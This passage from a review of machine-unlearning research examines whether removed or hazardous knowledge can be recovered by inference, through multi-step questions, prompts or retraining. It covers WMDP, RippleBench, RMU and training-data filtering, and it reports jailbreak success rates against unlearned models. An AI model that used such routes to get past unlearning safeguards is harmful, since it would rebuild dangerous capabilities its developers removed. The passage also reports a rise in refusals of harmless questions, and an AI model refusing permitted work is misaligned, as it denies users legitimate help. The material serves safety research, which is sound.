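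The results also varied with the training method and the number of targets. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on Qwen, NPO with the cut scored −0.051, meaning the supporting paths became slightly stronger on average. With full fine-tuning, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.729 for 200, although the additional targets had fewer known paths and the search may have covered them less well.

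### Whether the model makes the deduction itself

None of these three studies requires the unlearned model to combine the premises. A program applies the rules to the family facts, o4-mini reasons over the facts from YAGO, and the minimum-cut score measures only whether the premises survive. These methods are a reasonable test of what a determined questioner could recover by collecting facts and reasoning from them, but they don't show that the model would state the removed fact if simply asked for it.

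Earlier results suggest that a model may fail to deduce an erased fact from the facts that remain. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J could state nearly all of its new facts but rarely combined them to answer MQuAKE's questions. A model that writes out its reasoning may do better.

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) comes closer to testing this kind of deduction by questioning the edited model one step at a time. In its main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The tester then asks which house Harry belongs to and which school has that house. If the model answers "Gryffindor" and "Hogwarts", the tester can easily recover the old fact.

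They built their benchmark, KnowGIC, by asking models to reason aloud about a fact, turning the reasoning into triples, and having people correct the result. It has 1,406 chains of one to five questions. For each question, p is the probability that the model's response contains the original answer. The strength of a chain of n questions is the product

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If R′ is the strength after the edit, the score for indirect fact recovery is the average of R′ / R over all chains, weighted by 1/√n so that shorter chains count more. A score near 1 means the edit barely weakened the chains that lead to the old fact.

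In the Harry Potter case, AlphaEdit had perfect efficacy on Llama 3 8B, yet 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. The direct question scored 0.200, compared with 0.814 for chains of two questions and 0.402 for chains of five. The paper reports an overall score of 0.780, but its formula and the scores for each length imply about 0.63. By either figure, most of the indirect evidence survived.

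Over the whole benchmark, the results for Llama 3 8B were:

| | Indirect recovery (lower is better) | Preservation of related facts | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 | 0.958 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 | 0.792 |
| RECT | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.708 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 | 0.696 | 0.875 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 | 0.833 |

RECT and PRUNE are two other methods that change the weights. The methods that left the fewest ways to deduce the old fact also did the most damage to related facts, as happened with unlearning. The scoring makes this trade-off almost unavoidable here, because every step of a chain after the first usually concerns another subject, such as Gryffindor, and the preservation score counts those facts. An edit can do well on both measures only by changing facts about Harry, such as his house. As with many edits, the request doesn't settle whether his house should change,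 since Ilvermorny could instead have a Gryffindor house.

In *ThinkEval*, the tester chooses the sequence of questions and draws the conclusion. The edited model's answers may include that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is at Hogwarts, but not that Harry went to Hogwarts. The benchmark therefore shows that a user who asks enough questions can get the premises from the model, which is a weaker result than showing that the model makes the deduction unprompted.

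Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, ask the unlearned model single questions that require it to link several facts itself. To create the questions, they ask the original model about a person, such as Stephen King, and about each thing mentioned in its answers, then turn the answers into a graph. From the graph they generate direct questions, such as who wrote *The Shining*, and longer ones, such as who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. They test 12 unlearning methods, using only questions that the original model answered correctly. The longer questions often recovered answers that the direct ones did not.

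To explain this, the researchers examined the models' internal activations with PatchScopes, a tool that translates them into text. The models mostly processed direct questions through the main pathways, which unlearning tends to disrupt, but tended to process longer questions through other pathways, which often stayed intact.

This is good evidence that the answer was still in the model, but the failure differs from the one in the family example. To get from Jack Torrance to Stephen King, the model must use either the fact that the removal was meant to erase, that King wrote *The Shining*, or a direct link it learned between the character and the author. In either case, the removal missed something stored in the model. In the family example, the model would instead deduce the erased fact from others that nobody tried to erase.

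Other researchers argue that a removal should cover more than the original statement. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) include rewordings, reversed relations, questions that need one step of reasoning, and versions that describe the subject differently. By this definition, removing the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt should also stop the model from naming Wyatt's mother. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) object that current methods work on separate sentences and overlook the relations between facts.

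How far a removal should go depends on its purpose. The usual standard, which Shah and colleagues also state, is that the model should behave as though it had never been trained on the removed data. A model that was never trained on the child fact but had learned the husband and father facts could still deduce the child fact, and it would meet this standard. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than retraining the model from scratch without the fact would achieve. A person who wants their own record out of the training data may need only the usual standard, but someone who wants to keep a secret needs deep unlearning.

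Comparing the unlearned model with one trained on everything except the target fact would also help to separate memory from inference. If both answered the target question correctly equally often, the remaining facts would be enough to explain the unlearned model's correct answers, but if the unlearned model did so more often, it would probably still hold some trace of the original fact.

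## Removing hazardous knowledge, and the case for inference from the class

Developers sometimes want to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, because a capable model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. They also want to keep the ordinary science around that area, but the model or its user might be able to work out part of the removed knowledge from it.

### The WMDP benchmark

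Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released a test that has become standard in this research. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A public test can't ask about the most dangerous details, so the experts who wrote it asked about closely related knowledge, such as earlier research that a dangerous project would build on. The benchmark treats this specialist knowledge as something to remove while keeping general science. Li and colleagues expect that removing it will also remove much of the dangerous detail.

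They treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

Their removal method, which they called CUT and later papers call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the model's internal vectors when it processes hazardous text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, write the quantity that it minimises, on average over many tokens, in roughly this form:

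α‖M(t) − c·u‖² + ‖M(s) − M₀(s)‖²

Here t is a token from hazardous text and s is a token from harmless text. M gives a token's vector at one layer of the model during training, and M₀ gives it in the original model. The first term pulls vectors for hazardous text towards a random vector u, scaled by c. The second keeps vectors for harmless text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The method greatly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved scores on general tests such as MMLU.

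### Measuring the loss at every distance

WMDP and MMLU leave a wide gap between them. A model could lose its dangerous virology, keep its history and law, and also lose much of what it knew about vaccines, without either score revealing it. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test for the knowledge in between. They released it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They made the questions in three steps:

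1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the Wikipedia topic behind each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. This gave 584 topics.
2. A search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic.
3. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

The result is 352,961 different questions, ordered by distance from the removed topics. For influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and after that the articles gradually become unrelated, such as lists of films. Some of the rankings are odd. The articles closest to the herbicide Agent Orange include one on an album of the same name and one on blood oranges. When crowd workers compared a very close article with a distant one, they chose the one ranked closer 85 to 97%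 of the time. When both articles were distant, they agreed with the ranking no more often than chance.

To score a removal, Rinberg and colleagues compare the model before it, θ, with the model after it, θ′. The loss on a topic c is

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

where U is the share of questions about c that the model answers correctly. They average Δ over all topics at the same distance from a removed topic and plot the average against distance. This gives a curve instead of a single score.

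All eight removal methods tested on Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy most near the removed topics, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing about the area, the recovery was smooth. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on hazardous text and keeps it low on other text, and TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, greatly lowered accuracy at every distance. Two other methods had almost no effect on distant topics.

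Across eight versions of the model saved during training, accuracy kept falling under RMU, whereas under ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. A developer who uses only the WMDP score to decide when to stop training could therefore pick a version that needlessly loses accuracy elsewhere.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the removal method and hardly at all on the model. They repeated their Llama test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, and the curves nearly coincided. But ELM is the only method they ran on all four models. They ran RMU on two and the other six methods on Llama alone, so the conclusion is well supported only for ELM.

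### The gap next to the target

Most of the methods lowered accuracy much less on the questions closest to the removed topics than on the original WMDP questions, even when both concerned the same subject. Rinberg and colleagues infer that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave most of the concept in place.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The correct option is C in 44.1% of the generated questions and B in 37.6%. If the researchers kept the options in that order, a model that knew nothing and always answered C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The generated questions may also be easier than the expert-written ones. The crowd study found that difficulty didn't change with distance, but it compared generated questions only with one another, so it can't rule this out. The gap is also much smaller when the researchers plot accuracy against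 the similarity of the articles rather than rank.

If even half of the gap is real, it is a problem for WMDP's design, which relies on removal spreading from the questions Li and colleagues can publish to the details they can't. RippleBench shows removal fading quickly just outside the tested questions. But much of that surrounding knowledge is ordinary encyclopaedia biology that developers want to keep, so this result is partly a success.

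### Removal that does spread

Zhang and colleagues found that training models to unlearn answers to some harmful requests also made them much less likely to answer others. They took 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark, trained models to unlearn answers to 100 of them, and tested the models on the other 100. The training method was a version of NPO with refusals added. With ten handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to the unseen requests 67.8% of the time before the training and 0.8% afterwards. Training the model only to refuse, without unlearning the harmful answers, left the rate at 54.3%.

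They attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers. The model's internal vectors for these answers lie close together, even when the crimes differ, and the answers share many steps and phrases. After unlearning, even the opening "Here's a plan" became unlikely before a harmful answer, while similar openings stayed likely before harmless ones.

Some attacks still worked. One that repeatedly rewrites its prompt succeeded on 15% of the unseen requests with Llama and 26% with Mistral 7B. The failures were often open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity, which a model can write in many ways. The spread was also weak for subtle harms, such as biased judgements, and for requests whose harm depends on context. Llama also refused 29.6% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 4.0%.

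This result and RippleBench's seem opposite because the two studies measured different things. RippleBench tests knowledge of facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for help with a crime and counted harmful answers. They also asked 100 harmless questions about related subjects, and Llama still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. A model can therefore become less likely to give a certain kind of answer across a whole class of requests and still hold most of the facts that such an answer would use.

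### An argument in five premises

The case that a model could regain hazardous knowledge by inference from a class runs as follows:

1. A removal takes away a property of one member of a class.
2. The model still knows that the member belongs to the class.
3. The model still knows that the class has the property, or that enough other members have it.
4. The model or its user draws the inference.
5. The property inferred is the part that made the knowledge dangerous.

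The conclusion depends on all five. Deep unlearning, which blocks every deduction of a removed fact, deals with rules that hold without exception. Rules about classes usually have exceptions, so inference from the class is probabilistic.

Take an invented plant, the dunmallow, in an invented genus of 21 species. A developer removes the fact that the dunmallow is poisonous. The model still places it in the genus and still holds that 18 of the other 20 species are poisonous. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimates of this kind, gives the probability that the next case has a property after s of n known cases have had it:

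P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the dunmallow, this is 19/22, or about 0.86. The rule assumes that, before counting, every possible share of poisonous species was equally likely, and that the dunmallow is no more unusual than its relatives. Someone more sceptical, who began with the belief that one plant in ten is poisonous and gave that belief the weight of ten observations, would get 19/30, or about 0.63. Even then, much of the removed knowledge can be inferred from the class.

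To block the inference by bringing Laplace's estimate down to 1/2, the developer would have to remove the same fact about 16 of the 18 poisonous relatives, leaving two poisonous species and two harmless ones. Removing it for all 18 would lower the estimate to 1/4. The remaining facts would then suggest that the dunmallow is safe, and a forager who asked the model about it could come to harm.

Suppose the removed entry also said how many days the root must soak before people can eat it. If the relatives need anything from 1 to 40 days, with no pattern, a reader who knows the genus has about a one in forty chance of naming the right number. Procedures are also hard to infer, because every step has to be right. Even if knowing the class gave a reader an 86% chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, the reader would get a whole ten-step procedure right only about 22%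 of the time. A reader can infer a detail from the class when all its members share it. If the whole genus needed the same soaking time, anyone who knew the time for one relative would know it for the dunmallow. But quantities and procedures are often the details that vary most within a class.

### Whether the removed property is gone

If the model still holds the property, it can answer correctly about the dunmallow without inference. Researchers disagree about how often removal succeeds, partly because they test for it differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same. By that standard, RMU and NPO erase knowledge, and the study's measure of what the model holds internally falls to the level for items it never knew.

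*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that simple linear methods can still read information about the forgotten data from a model's internal vectors. Both findings could be right, since a classifier may detect traces that the model can't use to answer questions. RMU's effect may also be shallower than its scores suggest. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite an analysis that attributes much of this effect to noise that enters the model's computation when it detects a hazardous topic, while the knowledge remains in the model.

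More generally, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that targeted retraining can often recover removed knowledge.

These doubts make the argument from the class harder to test. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that removed facts were often easier to recover through multi-step questions than through direct ones, and suggests that the relations between facts had survived and supported indirect reasoning. But the model may instead have kept the fact itself and recalled it when asked in a different way, as may also have happened with the longer questions of Shah and colleagues.

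### Whether the class survives

If a model no longer knows that the dunmallow belongs to the genus, a user can tell it so in one sentence, since class membership is seldom secret. Whether the model still knows the general property of the class matters more. Developers have good reason to keep such properties, because textbooks teach them and people need them for their own safety. On RippleBench, performance recovers with distance from the removed topic, which suggests that most removal methods leave this kind of knowledge largely intact, though the benchmark doesn't score class properties separately. Gradient difference and TAR are exceptions, since both do damage at every distance.

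A developer could also remove the supporting facts. But Wang and colleagues found with the *Harry Potter* novels that when a developer removes every known route to a fact, the model also loses some related facts. In biology, those might include facts that a doctor or a farmer needs from the model.

### Whether anyone draws the inference

A person who has both premises can draw the conclusion about the dunmallow without help, but it is less certain that a model does. The edited models tested on TAXI chose the properties of a subject's new category less than half the time, though they were small and had no chance to reason in writing.

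*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) gives a better idea of what newer models can rebuild. Researchers made three models unlearn well-known algorithms, then set them problems that those algorithms solve. When probed, the models showed no knowledge of the removed algorithm in 90 to 96% of their answers. Yet without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the middle range of the study's ratings.

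With hints, some unlearned versions recovered an algorithm more often than the original model did. One of the algorithms reverses a rearrangement of text that compression programs use. Given moderately strong hints, unlearned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered this algorithm in 37.5% of attempts, while the original recovered it in 0.8%. Unlearning can't have added knowledge of the algorithm, so it probably changed how the model used the hints. This makes recovery rates a less reliable measure of what a model remembers.

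Reinventing an algorithm also differs from inferring a property from a class. The models had no set of similar algorithms to generalise from, so they had to work out a procedure. In that respect the result is stronger than the argument needs, since a model that can rebuild a whole procedure could surely infer that a plant is poisonous. But algorithms are unusually easy to rebuild. Unlike how long a root must soak, whether an algorithm works can be determined by logic alone, and a program can check it in seconds.

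If models often restored removed facts by inferring them from related ones, facts with many connections should come back most often. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) tested how a fact's connections to other knowledge affect its recall in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After removal with the Who's Harry Potter method, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, it became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models recalled well-connected facts less often than isolated ones. Evidently, connections don't help bring facts back under every removal method. Gradient ascent may have damaged the connections along with the facts, leaving little to infer from.

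### Whether the inferred part is the dangerous part

This premise is the weakest. A model can infer a yes-or-no property of the dunmallow from its class, but a cautious person would have assumed that property anyway. Li and colleagues make a related point about WMDP when they distinguish knowledge from the ability to combine it in the right sequence. A general warning that most members of a class are dangerous is usually public, and it protects more people than it endangers.

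The premise holds in some cases where the general property is the secret, for instance if everyone knows how to exploit a kind of software flaw and a developer has removed only the fact that one program contains it. An attacker who learns that most similar programs have the flaw would then know where to look. The conclusion would still be a guess, but a useful one because software is easy to test. A guess that is 86% likely to be right saves much less work when testing it requires a laboratory.

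### Rebuilding from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues make a broader claim, which doesn't depend on classes. They argue that a model can reconstruct a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept, as a programmer might work out an attack on a computer system from basic programming concepts. On their account, knowledge usually means localised facts, while a capability emerges when many pieces from different fields work together. A developer can try to delete a particular fact, but a capability isn't stored in one place, and its parts are too useful to delete. They conclude that unlearning is far better suited to removing particular data, such as someone's private records, than to controlling what a model can do.

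This is the strongest case for worry, because it explains how a model might recover procedures as well as general properties. But Barez and colleagues only argue that such rebuilding can happen, and don't measure how often it does. The study of algorithms supports their argument, though in a field where much can be worked out by reasoning alone.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removed knowledge can return through the prompt. In their example, a model has a few basic concepts, such as having a tail and being big or striped. It defines a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer then removes the tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. In symbols, with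 M for the original model, M̂ for the model after removal and x for a question about tigers,

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

so the right prompt makes the two models answer alike. Better unlearning wouldn't help, because even a model that had never seen a tiger in its training data could use the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

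Their point is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. The user in the example already knows what a tiger is, so the danger depends on how much the model can add to the user's description from general knowledge. The definition of a tiger covers nearly all there is to know about it, but describing the dunmallow to the model would not help the user learn how long to soak it.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

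Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data avoids the question of whether a later removal worked, because the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list about hazardous biology, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

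Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers also dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored about at chance on this version. The filters had only minor effects on general ability. The filtered models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

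These results are good indirect evidence that models can't easily infer removed facts from what they know about the class. The filtered models kept most of their general knowledge, and they should have beaten chance if that had been enough to infer specialist answers. The evidence is limited because the models were small and did not reason in writing, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them much less than the best models of that size. The filter also removed text about the surrounding class along with its dangerous members, which left the models fewer premises to reason from than a narrower removal would have.

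The same experiments confirm what Shumailov and colleagues predicted. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's internal vectors when it processes hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can already search for such documents gains little from a model that repeats their contents.

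O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. By the same reasoning, the details of a procedure should be easier to keep out of a model than a general property that thousands of harmless texts imply.

A recent commercial model is a less encouraging case. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training of K3.1 Pro, an open model. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Most of the gain over K3 therefore came without the material. Barez and colleagues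 would predict this, since a strong programmer can work out much of an attack from ordinary knowledge of software. But K3.1 Pro is an extension of K3, which may have learned about cyberattacks in its own training, so the comparison can't show how much of this knowledge K3.1 Pro inferred and how much it inherited.

### Teaching false facts instead

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, rather than just leaving them ignorant. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazardous documents in two ways. One version contained errors that only an expert would notice, and the other replaced much of the content with school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training.

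The false documents brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The models couldn't have learned true facts from false statements, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

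Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their false claims firmly, but all their documents about a claim followed a single description. Claude rewrote each hazardous document separately, so two documents on the same subject could contain different errors, as O'Brien and colleagues also suspect. If a model is trained on documents that give ten incompatible false values for the dunmallow's soaking time, nothing in them favors any one value. Making the falsehoods consistent across a whole field would take much more work, and it would also lead the model to give honest users wrong answers.

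### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test the whole argument in a hazardous domain. RippleBench measures which nearby facts survive, but not what a model can infer from them. The study of algorithms tests whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge, but it has no class from which to infer that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out the class together with its members, so their results don't show whether a model could infer the members from the class.

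A harmless version would be fairly easy to run with invented plants. Researchers could train one model on the facts about the dunmallow's relatives and another without them, and leave the dunmallow's own poison and soaking time out of both training sets. If only the first model judged the dunmallow poisonous, it would have inferred this from the class. The accuracy of its guesses about the soaking time would show how much detail a model can recover that way. The researchers could also vary how many relatives share each property, and let the models reason in writing before they answer. A hazardous version would need an answer key of real dangerous details, which few researchers could responsibly publish.
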